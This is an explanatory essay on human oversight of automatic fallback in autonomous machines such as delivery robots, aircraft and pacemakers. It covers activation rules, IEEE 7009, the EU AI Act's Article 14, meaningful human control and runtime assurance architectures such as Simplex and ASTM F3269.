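# Human Oversight of Automatic Fallback in Autonomous Systems: Activation, Disclosure and Audit

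## What automatic fallback is and how an activation rule works

In automatic fallback, a system switches itself to a state that its designers expect to be safer when a monitored condition is met. For example, a driverless car with a failed sensor pulls over and stops. Emergency Autoland, a function in some light aircraft, lands the aircraft when the pilot no longer can. Some pacemakers switch to a basic pacing programme called Safety Mode after a serious internal fault. These systems are autonomous in that they sense and act for periods without a person directing each step. A fallback can protect systems that use machine learning as well as those that run on a short set of fixed rules.

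Even a carefully designed system can still need a fallback. The University of York's *Understanding and controlling deviations from required behaviour* explains that random failures, such as a worn component, and systematic ones, such as a design error, can still make a system deviate from its safety requirements in operation, even if its engineers tried hard to meet them all. Somebody therefore has to set an activation rule beforehand, which states when the fallback starts, what it does, who can stop it and when it ends. The trigger is the measured condition that starts the fallback, and the fallback state is the condition the system moves to (stopped, landed, running in a basic mode).

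### Shutdown, alarm and handover

A plain shutdown only removes a function. When a robot's battery dies, the motors stop, but nobody has chosen whether the brakes hold or whether a light warns approaching cyclists. A fallback to a stop specifies both, and the robot remains active while stationary. A person may produce the same stop by pressing an emergency button, but that stop is not automatic because the person started it.

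In automatic fallback, the machine detects, decides and acts without a person, whereas an alarm relies on someone else to act. *Safety systems* (2024), a guide for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, defines a safety system as one that acts in response to a fault to protect against a radiological consequence. It counts an alarm as a safety system when a reading has left its expected range and an operator then takes the necessary safety action. An alarm within the normal range, which an operator answers with a routine adjustment, belongs to ordinary control. In nuclear practice, then, a person can be part of a safety system.

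In doubtful cases, ONR also asks whether normal operation could continue without the system, as it can without a safety system. A reserve ventilation fan that starts when the first fan fails is hard to classify this way because it returns the plant to exactly its previous state, and ONR prefers to class it as plant control. A fallback usually gives up part of normal operation, such as the rest of the car's trip.

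Handing control to a person differs from automatic fallback. A takeover request is a system's signal that the operator must resume control within a stated time (UN rules on automated driving call it a transition demand). The operator is whoever uses or supervises the system in operation, such as a pilot, driver, clinician, patient or remote supervisor. The danger remains until the operator responds, so automated vehicles may combine a takeover request with automatic fallback. If nobody answers the request, the vehicle performs a minimal risk manoeuvre to reach a minimal risk condition, a stable state that is usually a stop.

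### Why stopping is safe for some machines only

Engineers call a system fail-safe if it stops safely when something goes wrong, and fail-operational if it keeps working at reduced capacity. Which kind a machine needs depends largely on whether it has what Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, call passive safety, meaning that it remains safe if it does nothing. A delivery robot on a pavement more or less has this property. An aircraft in flight does not, and neither does a pacemaker, since a patient whose heart depends on pacing may lose consciousness within seconds if the device stops. The fallback for these machines has to keep them operating in a simpler way.

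Some cases fall in between. Farrell and colleagues, reporting on a research workshop, describe a drone for inspecting underground mines that must retrace its path and land after a failure such as signal loss, so it has to keep flying before it can stop. This fallback is itself quite risky, because GPS does not work in a mine and the drone could hit the walls or, at worst, cause a fire or explosion.

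"Fail-safe" is also shorthand for safe against a particular hazard. ONR gives the example of a seat belt buckle, which manufacturers design so that its most likely failures leave it closed. This is safe in a collision but unsafe in a fire afterwards, when the passenger needs to get out. Similarly, a delivery robot that stands still will not run into anyone, but it may block a wheelchair user, and on a road crossing it is an obstacle in traffic.

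### The parts of an activation rule

A hypothetical delivery robot travels on pavements at 1.5 metres per second, a brisk walking pace, under a remote supervisor who watches several robots at once. It stops when its position error exceeds 0.5 metres for 2 seconds. The full version of this activation rule has seven parts.

| Part of the rule | Delivery robot |
|---|---|
| Monitored signal | Position error: the software's running estimate of how far the robot may be from its computed position |
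| Threshold | 0.5 m |
| Persistence time | 2 seconds without a break |
| Blocking condition | The robot is on a road crossing; the block lasts 12 seconds at most |
| Fallback state | Stationary, brakes on, lights flashing, message sent to the supervisor |
| Override | The supervisor can cancel the stop and steer the robot by camera |
| Exit condition | Position error below 0.3 m for 10 seconds, and the supervisor confirms |

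The monitored signal is an estimate, because a robot cannot measure its true position error without knowing its true position. The software compares readings from cameras, wheels and satellites to compute how far off the robot could be. If the readings all drift together, the estimate stays small while the real error grows, and the robot keeps driving. This is a missed activation, in which the fallback fails to start although the danger is present. The opposite mistake is a false activation, in which the fallback starts although the danger is absent. This can happen when a tall building scatters the satellite signal for three seconds while the robot is exactly where it should be.

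Changing the threshold or the persistence time makes one of these two mistakes less likely and the other more likely. Writing *e* for the position error, the trigger holds at time *t* if *e* has stayed above 0.5 m at every moment from *t* − 2 seconds to *t*. A longer persistence time filters out more blips, but the robot keeps moving in the meantime. At speed *v*, with persistence time *T* and braking rate *a*, it covers *vT* + *v*²/(2*a*) between the first excessive reading and standstill. At 1.5 m/s, with braking at 1.5 m/s², it travels 3 m while waiting and 0.75 m while braking. Requiring the error to exceed the threshold "without a break" can also keep the rule from ever stopping the robot. For example, an error of 0.6 m that dips to 0.49 m for a single reading every 1.9 seconds restarts the clock each time, so the trigger never holds.

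Setting every activation threshold low causes unnecessary stops, and ONR warns against assuming that these are harmless. Too many of them mean more restarts, which can be more dangerous than steady running. They also put operators under pressure to resume before anyone has resolved the fault, and weaken confidence that a safety action is responding to a real demand. A supervisor who has cleared forty unnecessary stops in a morning may well clear the next one without checking it.

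The blocking condition exists because the fallback state is sometimes worse than carrying on. On a crossing, the robot slows to 0.8 m/s and continues to the far kerb, which takes 10 seconds on a road 8 m wide. If it has not arrived after 12 seconds, something else is wrong and it stops anyway. ONR calls this kind of automatic block an inhibit and advises giving it a maximum duration, which engineers build into the equipment where practicable. If the robot detects the crossing from its position on the map, the block depends on the same position estimate that is in doubt, so a separate sensor that detects the kerb would be a better basis.

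An override is an operator's action that prevents, stops or reverses a fallback. ONR distinguishes it from a veto, which suspends a function for planned work such as maintenance, but concedes that plants use these terms inconsistently. ONR is wary of overrides because their safety normally depends on the operator having understood the situation correctly, and it holds that they should not be available as part of safety systems. The same guide nevertheless permits overriding cooling or containment where nothing else would avoid more severe consequences, though it never permits overriding the systems that shut a reactor down. These passages seem to conflict, but ONR probably means the override as an emergency measure outside the safety system.

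The exit condition uses a lower figure (0.3 m) than the threshold (0.5 m) so that a robot hovering around 0.5 m does not repeatedly stop and start.

A good rule also covers failure of the monitor. Some industrial sensors send a small current even when they read zero, so the absence of current indicates a broken wire. ONR cites a circuit in which such a break both reveals the fault and starts the safety function. The delivery robot could treat half a second without a fresh estimate as an excessive error, but a frozen program that keeps reporting 0.1 m would pass that check. ONR regards dangerous, hidden faults like this as the greatest threat to a safety function, and only periodic testing reveals them. Separating the monitor from the rest of the system helps with some of them. This separation is part of runtime assurance, a design in which a simple, verified monitor switches from a complex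 controller to a simple, safe one.

### When people can exercise control

People can control a fallback by approving the rule beforehand, overriding it during the event, or auditing the event afterwards and changing the rule.

Approval has the widest effect, because when an engineer, a company safety board or a regulator accepts 0.5 m and 2 seconds, the decision applies to every robot in the fleet. Those who approve have test data and time to think, but they know nothing about conditions on a particular street on a particular day. The supervisor can see the street through the camera, but she has only 2 seconds between the first excessive reading and the brakes. Most of the urgency ends once the robot has stopped, which is not true of an aircraft. How quickly a person would have to take over varies widely between systems. At the workshop that Farrell and colleagues describe, a group scored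 its case studies from 0 to 5 on human take-over time, and some got a 5 while others got a 1 or 2. The group called its scores subjective, so they show little more than that the systems differ.

An audit takes place after an activation, too late to change it. It relies on an event record, the stored data used to reconstruct the activation. Suppose the records show that most of a month's stops happened beside the same glass-fronted building, with the robot correctly placed each time. The company might raise the persistence time to 3 seconds, which would prevent many of those stops but add 1.5 m of travel before every justified one. Someone then has to approve the new rule, and the oversight process repeats.

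More familiar terms describe only the middle moment. With a human in the loop, the system waits for a person's approval before it acts. With a human on the loop, it acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. With the human out of the loop, it acts while nobody is watching or nobody can intervene in time. The robot's supervisor is on the loop. If the robot needed her permission to stop, she would be in the loop, and the stop would, strictly speaking, no longer be an automatic fallback.

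These labels apply to individual functions rather than whole machines. Among the workshop's case studies, a hospital triage system leaves the final judgement to a clinician, who is in the loop, while people only supervise a fire-fighting drone. Either system could still contain a fallback that no one can cancel while it runs. A person who is out of the loop during the event may still control the rule, having written it or being able to rewrite it later, although people often use "out of the loop" to mean having no control at all.

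### The IEEE standard on fail-safe design

One technical standard, IEEE 7009-2024, directly addresses this subject. It covers the fail-safe design of autonomous and semi-autonomous systems. The IEEE, a professional body for engineers, authorised work on it in 2017 and published it in July 2024. In the abstract, IEEE (2024) describes a baseline of methods and tools for developing, implementing and using fail-safe mechanisms, and asks developers to design them "in a robust, transparent, and accountable manner". It also lists users and regulators as intended readers. Wallace, who chairs the working group that wrote the standard, calls it a "requirement-based framework" in *A Brief Introduction To The Evidence Base*, which suggests that it sets requirements for developers to meet rather than a design to copy.

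The original project authorisation, IEEE's *Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems* (2017), was more specific. It promised procedures for measuring, testing and certifying how well a system fails safely, on a scale from weak to strong. The published abstract mentions no such scale, so a city comparing two makes of delivery robot may not find a grade for either. The authorisation also said the standard was needed to provide clear criteria for ending compromised operations safely and consistently, which suits the pavement robot but is a rather poor fit for the pacemaker. *Evolution of the IEEE P7009 Standard* (2021), the group's progress paper, attributed failure to environmental stresses, the system's inadequate models of its environment, and wear. It worked through one use case from a heavily regulated sector and one from a lightly regulated sector.

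The working group also published the literature it had drawn on, which is unusual. Wallace explains that the group started from a larger collection of publications that engineers had assembled to inform industrial decisions. It searched that collection with forty terms, many of them word stems ("anomal", "inhibi", "tolerabl"), and reviewers then chose which results to include in the evidence base. The first formal version, from December 2022, had 263 sources. The current one has 505, including 365 systematic reviews and 70 empirical studies, but some of the 505 are for a planned extension of the standard. The published list, *7009X EB*, includes the inquiry into the Piper Alpha oil platform disaster and the final report on the loss of Air France flight 447. It also includes a well-known spoof from the *British Medical Journal*, a systematic review of randomised trials of parachutes.

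Wallace writes that a source's presence on the list does not imply that it influenced the standard. The evidence base therefore shows what the group had gathered, but readers cannot use it to trace a requirement to a specific finding.

The IEEE is developing a companion to the 2024 standard, the *Standard for Safety Management of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems*, which it authorised in November 2024. It concerns interventions when a system already in operation behaves anomalously. The 2024 standard deals mostly with design, whereas this one focuses more on the anomaly itself and the organisation that has to manage it.

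Three questions remain for any activation rule, including the delivery robot's. Who controls activation, the people who approved the rule or the operator on the day? Who is told about the fallback, and at what disclosure level, from nothing to full technical access? Who can check afterwards, from the event record, whether the robot should have stopped?

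## The case for a person who can command or cancel every activation

Some people argue that approving the activation rule beforehand is never enough, and that someone must also be able to start the fallback when the rule fails to start it and cancel it when it should not have started. They can accept a delivery robot that brakes by itself, provided its supervisor can make it brake sooner or release the brakes afterwards.

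Critics of autonomous weapons have long argued for similar human control. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) describes a dispute over the point in a military operation at which humans must have control. Roorda thinks NATO's existing targeting procedures preserve human control because people plan the attack and choose the means. O'Connell and Asaro insist that an operator make a "near-time decision" to initiate each attack. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) describes two policies from the same debate. Under "denied autonomy" a human controls every critical event, while under "supervised autonomy" people watch the weapon at all times and intervene when required. A right to cancel a fallback resembles supervised autonomy.

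The case for giving a person power over fallbacks cannot rest on the comparison with weapons alone. A weapon usually harms nobody while it waits for permission, but a fallback exists because waiting is dangerous.

### Why approval beforehand may not be enough

An activation rule can only cover situations its writers thought of. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), gives the example of a self-driving car that depends on road markings, which may be missing, damaged or deliberately altered. The system often cannot detect that it has left the conditions its designers assumed. A human supervisor who sees on camera that a robot has stopped across an ambulance bay can move it two metres, even if the rule doesn't mention ambulances.

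The EDPS calls human oversight essential in such situations, but only if the operator has enough time to react and a helpful interface. These conditions matter in its own example, a 2016 crash in which a Tesla on Autopilot failed to detect a white truck crossing the road against a bright sky. The driver, who could have braked, was killed. Although the crash is good evidence that designers miss things, it does little to show that a person who can intervene will catch what they missed. The EDPS also concludes that systems need safeguards to stop them operating outside their intended function, which amounts to asking for more automatic fallback.

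Another argument is about responsibility. When a cyclist rides into a stationary robot at dusk, someone should have to explain why it was there, and a machine cannot do that in any sense that matters to the cyclist. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, distinguishes being answerable (in a position to explain and justify what happened) from being accountable (a proper target for blame or sanctions). Holders of this view think only people and organisations can be either. They fear that if a machine acts without anyone in control, there will be what philosophers call a responsibility gap, in which harm occurs and no one meets the usual conditions for answering for it.

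The company that approved the 0.5-metre threshold can also explain it and pay compensation, so this argument does not by itself show that the supervisor should be the one to answer for the harm. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that some kinds of legal liability require only a fairly simple causal link to the harm. Criminal responsibility typically also requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. Holding the company liable may therefore be enough if the aim is to compensate the cyclist. The case for an override is stronger if the aim is to have a person who could have prevented this collision, because the people who approved the rule had no opportunity to intervene on the day.

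The remaining argument for an override is that sensors can fail. A function that nobody can cancel must rely on its own sensors to distinguish a danger from a fault. Suppose a damaged receiver holds the robot's estimated position error at 0.7 metres. The robot stops, as its rule requires, but the estimate never drops below 0.3 metres, so the exit condition is never met. Without an override, the robot stays there until someone carries it away, perhaps blocking a dropped kerb that a wheelchair user needs. This is a nuisance and somewhat dangerous on a pavement, but a false activation that keeps pushing an aircraft's nose down can kill everyone on board.

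The Boeing 737 MAX is the usual example of automation that pilots could not overcome. Its MCAS software adjusted the stabiliser automatically and sometimes pushed the nose down unexpectedly. According to the EDPS, pilots with inadequate training and little information about the system hesitated or struggled to override it, which contributed to two fatal crashes in 2018 and 2019. This example supports the demand for a manual override, but it also suggests that an override is of little use to people who have not learned to use it.

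Cancelling has a cost too, because an operator can cancel a fallback that was right. Over some period, let there be *F* false activations, each with a chance *h* of causing harm if it continues, and let the operator cancel a share *c* of them in time. Let there also be *G* justified activations, of which the operator wrongly cancels a share *w*, each with a chance *d* of ending in harm. If a correct cancellation is itself harmless, the override reduces total harm when

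*F* × *h* × *c* > *G* × *w* × *d*.

The figures in this example are invented but plausible. Of 1,000 robot stops, 900 are false, and 1 in 100 false stops would cause harm. If the supervisor cancels 80% of the false stops in time, she prevents 7.2 harmful events. If she also wrongly cancels 5% of the 100 justified stops and half of those cancellations end in harm, she causes 2.5, so the override is well worth having. But if she wrongly cancels more than about 14% of the justified stops, it does more harm than good. The sensor-fault argument is therefore good for some machines and some operators, and its strength depends on error and harm rates that have to be measured.

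### Pilots and the AI Act

Aviation law states this view most clearly. Section 91.3 of Title 14 of the US federal regulations (eCFR, *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*) makes the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft's operation and the "final authority" on it. In an in-flight emergency that requires immediate action, the pilot may depart from any rule in that part of the regulations as far as the emergency requires. The pilot must then send a written report if the head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) asks for one. According to the FAA's *Emergency Procedures* (2015), a pilot who departs from an air traffic control clearance under this power must also notify controllers as soon as possible and obtain an amended clearance.

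Section 91.3 appeals to defenders of human control because it has the same person make the decisions, explain them afterwards and answer for the flight. However, it covers the pilot's duties under the regulations, not how the aircraft must respond to the controls. On airliners with hard flight-envelope limits, for example, a pilot may be legally entitled to make a manoeuvre that the software will not carry out.

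The European Commission's *Article 14* sets out the EU AI Act's requirement that high-risk AI systems be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. This legal category includes certain sensitive uses and certain safety-related products. The provider, who puts the system on the market, must build in oversight measures where technically feasible, or identify measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses it, or do both. The people assigned to oversight must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations well enough to notice anomalies. They must also be able to interpret its output correctly and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

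Two of the powers in Article 14 correspond closely to commanding and cancelling a fallback. An overseer must be able to interrupt the system with a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. The overseer must also be able to decide, in any particular situation, to disregard, override or reverse the system's output.

Even so, Article 14 does not establish a right to cancel every activation. It grants these powers "as appropriate and proportionate", so a provider could argue that a cancel button on a particular fallback would be neither. The power to override applies to the AI system's output, and it is doubtful whether a stop triggered by a simple separate monitor counts as that output. Article 14 also provides for a halt in a safe state, but an aircraft in flight has no safe state in which to halt. Where the legislators wanted a person's approval before an action, they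 required it explicitly. For example, a deployer may not act on a match from remote biometric identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with exceptions for areas such as law enforcement and border control. Article 14 contains no similar requirement for machines that brake or land.

Article 14 also does not bind anyone yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the EU product laws in Annex I. If at least one unit of a model is lawfully on the market before the relevant date, the provider can keep selling that model without meeting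 the duties until its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

The same amendments changed how the AI Act applies to machinery, which probably matters more for the delivery robot. If the robot legally counts as machinery, Article 14 will not apply to it directly. Instead, the Commission must add matching requirements to the EU's machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Civil aviation also keeps its own system, but the Commission must take the AI Act's requirements into account when it makes aviation rules on AI safety components. For pilots and robot supervisors, the guarantees in Article 14 will therefore depend on other rules, which the Commission may not have written yet.

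### Tracking and tracing

Neither law specifies when a person has real control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven try to, starting from the demand for "meaningful human control" over weapons, which many people supported but could not define. They argue that having a human in the loop is not enough, since a person whose whole task is to press a button when a light comes on controls very little. Their account builds on a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza. As Kozlovski explains it, people are responsible for an outcome if they could recognise and respond to the relevant reasons, and if the way they decided was their own (which may not be true of someone drugged or brainwashed).

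From this they derive two conditions for a system. *Tracking* requires it to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. *Tracing* requires that at least one person involved in designing or operating the system understands what it can do and appreciates their own moral responsibility for its behaviour. Tracking in particular departs from the usual engineering idea of control. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* explains that tracking depends less on who operates the machine than on whether its behaviour changes when its controllers' reasons do.

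The robot's stop rule only partly passes the tracking test. It reflects the need to avoid hitting people, because the robot stops when its position is too uncertain, and the danger of standing in traffic, because the robot delays the stop on a road crossing. It does not reflect the wheelchair user's need to get past, because nothing in the rule measures whether anyone is waiting. The robot will stop at the same 0.5 metres on a wide, empty pavement and on a narrow, crowded one. In a missed activation, the robot also fails to respond to the fact that matters most, its real position.

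A supervisor can fill some of these gaps. In this framework the "system" includes the people and institutions around the machine, so the rule and the supervisor together may pass where the rule alone fails. But if she is busy with another robot and isn't watching this one, the wheelchair user's need has no effect on what the system does.

For the tracing condition, by contrast, someone's ability to cancel the stop is neither necessary nor sufficient. The engineer who chose the threshold may understand exactly how the position estimate can fail and may accept responsibility for it. So may a safety board that examined the tests properly. A supervisor who knows only that a red icon means "stopped" does not qualify, even if she can cancel the stop. Calvert likewise counts vehicle designers and regulators among those who exert control from a distance.

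Meaningful human control supports the view in this section less than its name suggests. It is a reason for an override mainly where a person on the spot can act on a consideration that the rule's writers could not build in. Even then, it may not settle what to do. Kozlovski argues that the relevant reasons sometimes favour no single action. If the robot is unsure of its position and a wheelchair user is waiting, moving the robot risks a collision, while leaving it in place may force her into the road. Someone still has to choose, but the company could do so in advance as easily as leave the choice to the supervisor.

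### What an overseer needs

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) set out in *Keeping an Eye on AI* what a person needs to oversee an AI system well. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, so having an override is not enough if nobody can use it properly.

In their framework, overseers need the right information and must notice it and interpret it correctly. For the robot, the supervisor's screen should therefore show which reading caused the stop and what is around the robot. She also needs permission to intervene and the skill to do it. Whether intervening is feasible depends on how much time and effort it takes and how often she must do it. Research on whether people can take over in time bears directly on this, and the two seconds before the brakes come on are unlikely to be enough.

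Expertise does not stop people from being swayed by a machine's advice. The EDPS cites a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, whatever their level of experience. A supervisor who has to decide whether "position lost" is true faces a similar temptation to accept it, although cancelling a fallback is a different task from reading scans.

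The overseer's intentions also matter, and they depend heavily on the employer. Gaube and colleagues list willingness among the conditions and warn about productivity targets that reward people for accepting AI output quickly. A robot company could easily create the opposite problem by paying supervisors per delivery, which would encourage them to cancel stops. Fear can instead discourage intervention. The EDPS notes that operators may leave a system's decision alone because they expect trouble if they override it and it later turns out to have been right.

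Formal oversight may also lack authority. The EDPS describes the algorithm that England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used in 2020 to standardise school grades. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied.

Gaube and colleagues turned their framework into a template and applied it to hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnostics. In the hiring case, they found that two designated overseers might each leave responsibility to the other. The template can therefore expose gaps on paper, but these exercises do not show how much harm an organisation prevents by filling them, so the list of conditions is not a tested method.

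### Blame without control

The most serious objection to this view is that a right to override can leave a person with the blame and no real control. A company might give a supervisor a cancel button, have her watch fifteen robots, and make her contractually responsible for safe operation. If a robot stops in a bad place and someone is hurt, the company can then point out that she could have moved it. Gaube and colleagues call this an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the agency to do so. The override may then be worse than none, because it draws attention away from those who chose the threshold and the staffing. For much the same reason, the EDPS says adding a human must not serve to deflect accountability for the system's decisions.

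Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that it is unfair to blame someone who lacked the relevant kind of control, and that courts may find such blame hard to enforce. This particularly damages the responsibility argument. If an override is meant to provide someone who can answer for the outcome, a person who could not have changed it does not serve that purpose, even if the contract clearly names her.

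Defenders reply that all this is a reason to design better overrides. Kozlovski discusses the 2018 crash in which Uber's self-driving test car, with a safety driver on board, killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian. On his account, simply naming that driver as the responsible person would not achieve tracing, because the responsible person would also have needed suitable physical and mental training and a system that made it technically possible to act on the responsibility. An override should then be judged by whether a trained person could realistically have used it. If not, the blame should move to whoever set up the job that way.

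A good override is achievable for the delivery robot. The screen could show the failed reading next to the camera picture, and a cancellation could expire after ten seconds so that the rule takes effect again. The company could limit how many robots one person watches and stop treating cleared stops as a sign of good work. These measures help because the robot has already stopped and the supervisor has time to think.

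The reply is much weaker when the supervisor has to decide before the fallback acts. Giving her three more seconds to prevent a stop means letting a robot that may be lost travel another 4.5 metres. Better screens and training can reduce the time she needs, but not to zero. If the danger develops faster than a trained person can assess it, defenders of this view have to accept either a later fallback or an override that works only once the fallback has begun. Most of them could probably accept such an override for a robot on a pavement. It is harder to accept for a machine whose fallback cannot be undone, and in that case it is difficult to defend the demand that a person be able to cancel every activation.

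## The case for acting without a person on a rule approved in advance

Some dangers leave too little time for a person to decide, and others arise because the only person who could decide is unconscious or disoriented. In either case, a fallback that waits for a person will come too late. Supporters of automatic activation conclude that people must exercise control earlier, when engineers and regulators approve the activation rule, the tests supporting it and the limits on its use.

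*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a training flight over Arizona in May 2016 in which an F-16 student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g (nine times the force of gravity). His aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A cockpit voice warned him about his altitude, and his instructor, watching from another aircraft, radioed him three times to recover. During the third call, an automatic system took over and pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The aircraft had been losing at least 900 feet a second, so a delay of four seconds would probably have killed him.

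The instructor could see what was wrong and had the authority to order a recovery, but he couldn't fly the student's aircraft. Even with remote control of it, he would have had only a few seconds to decide whether the student was unconscious or just slow to pull out.

Supporters also argue that people decide better in advance, with test data and time to think, than in an emergency, when they have one chance to decide, under stress and often with conflicting instrument readings. The people who approve the rule can also meet the tracing condition.

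The argument therefore depends on how good the approval is. Nobody can examine every situation in which a large neural network might steer badly, so supporters need a design in which people approve a part small enough to check thoroughly. Runtime assurance is meant to be such a design.

### From Simplex to ASTM F3269

The best-known form of runtime assurance is Simplex, an architecture from the 1990s. Lui Sha's 2001 paper, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity", sets out the idea behind it. Crenshaw (2008) describes Simplex as combining two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

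Sorting a list is a simple example. A fast, complicated program sorts the list, and a short checker tests whether every item is present and in order. If the check fails, a slow program, which engineers have proved correct, sorts the list again. The result is always right, even though nobody has proved the fast program correct.

A vehicle is harder, because it cannot take back the last ten metres and try again. The check has to look ahead. In a car with learned driving software, it would work like this:

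1. The complex controller (the learned software) steers, accelerates and brakes in normal driving.
2. Many times a second, the monitor checks whether the safe controller could still stop the car before it hits anything.
3. When the answer is about to become no, the switching condition holds, and a switch cuts off the complex controller's commands.
4. The safe controller, a simple braking program that engineers verified beforehand, stops the car.
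5. Control returns to the complex controller once a release condition holds.

In step 2, the monitor must detect trouble before the system breaks a safety limit. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. The car hasn't hit anything, but no controller can prevent the crash. They therefore separate the *constraint set*, which contains every state in which no safety limit has been broken, from the smaller *safe set*, which contains the states from which the system can stay within the limits indefinitely. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) describes a similar arrangement, in which engineers certify the simple controller in advance to keep the machine inside a prescribed safety region.

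Without a release condition, such as the delivery robot's exit condition, control could switch back and forth between the two controllers in step 5 several times a second. Hobbs and colleagues call a system *latched* if it stays in the fallback until a release condition holds. That condition may include a person's confirmation.

Runtime assurance is attractive for machine learning because the monitor works the same way whatever the complex controller is. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers do not have to repeat the safety verification each time they change that controller. A company could retrain its driving software every week without changing the approved braking rule.

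Aviation has a standard for this idea, F3269, which the standards organisation ASTM first approved in 2017. The current version, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), is mainly for drones but may also apply to aircraft with pilots. It offers runtime assurance as an alternative or supplement to verifying the complex function itself at the design stage. One of its worked examples is a system that stops an aircraft from flying into the ground.

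| Part of the architecture | What it does | In the ground-collision example |
|---|---|---|
| Complex function | Controls the aircraft in normal operation | The pilot |
| Input manager | Checks that incoming data are plausible and consistent | Checks on flight and terrain data |
| Safety monitor | Compares behaviour with the trigger threshold | Prediction that ground impact is imminent |
| Recovery function | Supplies verified, safe commands | An autopilot that flies a recovery |
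| Switch | Passes on commands from exactly one source | Transfer of control between pilot and autopilot |

ASTM classes the pilot as the "unassured function", since even a licensed pilot may be disoriented or incapacitated. American aviation law makes the same person the final authority on the aircraft. These descriptions are compatible, because a pilot can hold final authority and still become incapacitated, but they lead designers to different choices.

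The standard sets an outer boundary on what is acceptable and a trigger threshold inside it. The recovery function works in the space between them, ideally bringing the aircraft back inside the threshold so that the complex function can resume. If the aircraft crosses the outer boundary, the runtime assurance has failed, even without a collision.

ASTM also requires designers to work out where the protection exists. *D*<sub>M</sub> is the set of conditions in which at least one monitor has been shown to detect misbehaviour, and *D*<sub>R</sub> is the set in which at least one recovery function has been shown to work. The protected region is their overlap, *D*<sub>M</sub> ∩ *D*<sub>R</sub>. If a drone's monitor works only in daylight and its recovery function works only in winds below 10 m/s, the drone is protected only in daylight with winds below 10 m/s. Designers must ensure that operators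 use the system only inside the overlap, and the standard does not cover what happens outside it.

The standard requires designers to quantify every delay from sensor reading to completed recovery, and to ensure that the system detects failures in its own safety components ("shall"). It only recommends that they set the threshold to give an acceptable false-alarm rate ("should"). A system could therefore comply and still start its fallback so often that operators come to hate it.

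ASTM warns against relying on runtime assurance to make up for a bad complex controller, as do Hobbs and colleagues. Suppose a car's fallback fails once in every 1,000 times it is needed, to use an invented figure. If the learned software drives towards an obstacle once a year, the car will crash on average once in 1,000 years. If it does so once a day, the car will crash on average once in less than three years, even though the fallback is the same.

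### How early the switch has to happen

Suppose a car approaches a stationary lorry at speed *v*. The delivery robot's stopping formula applies here too, with *t* now the delay between the switching condition and the moment the brakes take effect. The braking term comes from slowing at a constant rate *a*, which takes *v*/*a* seconds at an average speed of *v*/2. The switching condition must therefore hold while the lorry is still at least this far away:

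*d* = *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*)

A car travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) and braking at 5 m/s² takes 22.5 m to stop once braking begins, whether a person or an automatic system starts it. An automatic system with a delay of 0.5 seconds adds 7.5 m, so it must switch 30 m before the point where the car has to stop. A person who needs 5 seconds adds 75 m, for a total of 97.5 m, and the car covers more than three quarters of that distance before braking begins. The 5 seconds are an assumption, and measured takeover times vary widely.

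The difference matters most when the sensors' range is too short. If they can reliably identify the lorry only within 60 m, the car hits it at full speed after 4 seconds, while the person is still working out what is happening. The car could go no faster than 10 m/s (36 km/h) if she is to have the full 5 seconds. With automatic braking, it could travel at about 22 m/s (80 km/h). A company that insists on a human decision therefore has to accept a much slower car or find much better sensors.

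A rule that alerts a person early enough to respond will also usually interrupt them more often for dangers that would have resolved themselves. At 97.5 m, many objects that seem to be in the way are not, because the road bends or the car is about to change lanes. There is less doubt at 30 m.

None of this supports automatic action when the danger develops slowly. A drone with ten minutes of battery left can wait 5 seconds for its operator to choose a landing place. The calculation supports acting without a person only when the delay would use up distance or height that the machine can't spare.

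### What the guarantee depends on

Runtime assurance has been proven safe only under certain conditions, though engineers sometimes say that it guarantees safety. A lot can go wrong when one of those conditions fails, as the example of the car shows.

The sensors and the model of the car and the road have to be accurate. If the sensors place the lorry 5 m farther away than it is, the car switches at 25 m instead of 30 and hits the lorry at about 7 m/s (25 km/h). If the model doesn't account for a wet road where the brakes achieve only 2.5 m/s², the car switches at 30 m and hits the lorry at 10.6 m/s (38 km/h). Designers can add a margin for such errors, but they have to know roughly how large the errors may be.

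The safe controller must also work when the system switches to it. It may have failed unnoticed, or it may depend on the same faulty part as the complex controller. Hobbs and colleagues mention that a failed navigation unit could lead an aircraft's collision-avoidance system to roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Checks for missing signals and implausible readings catch some of these faults.

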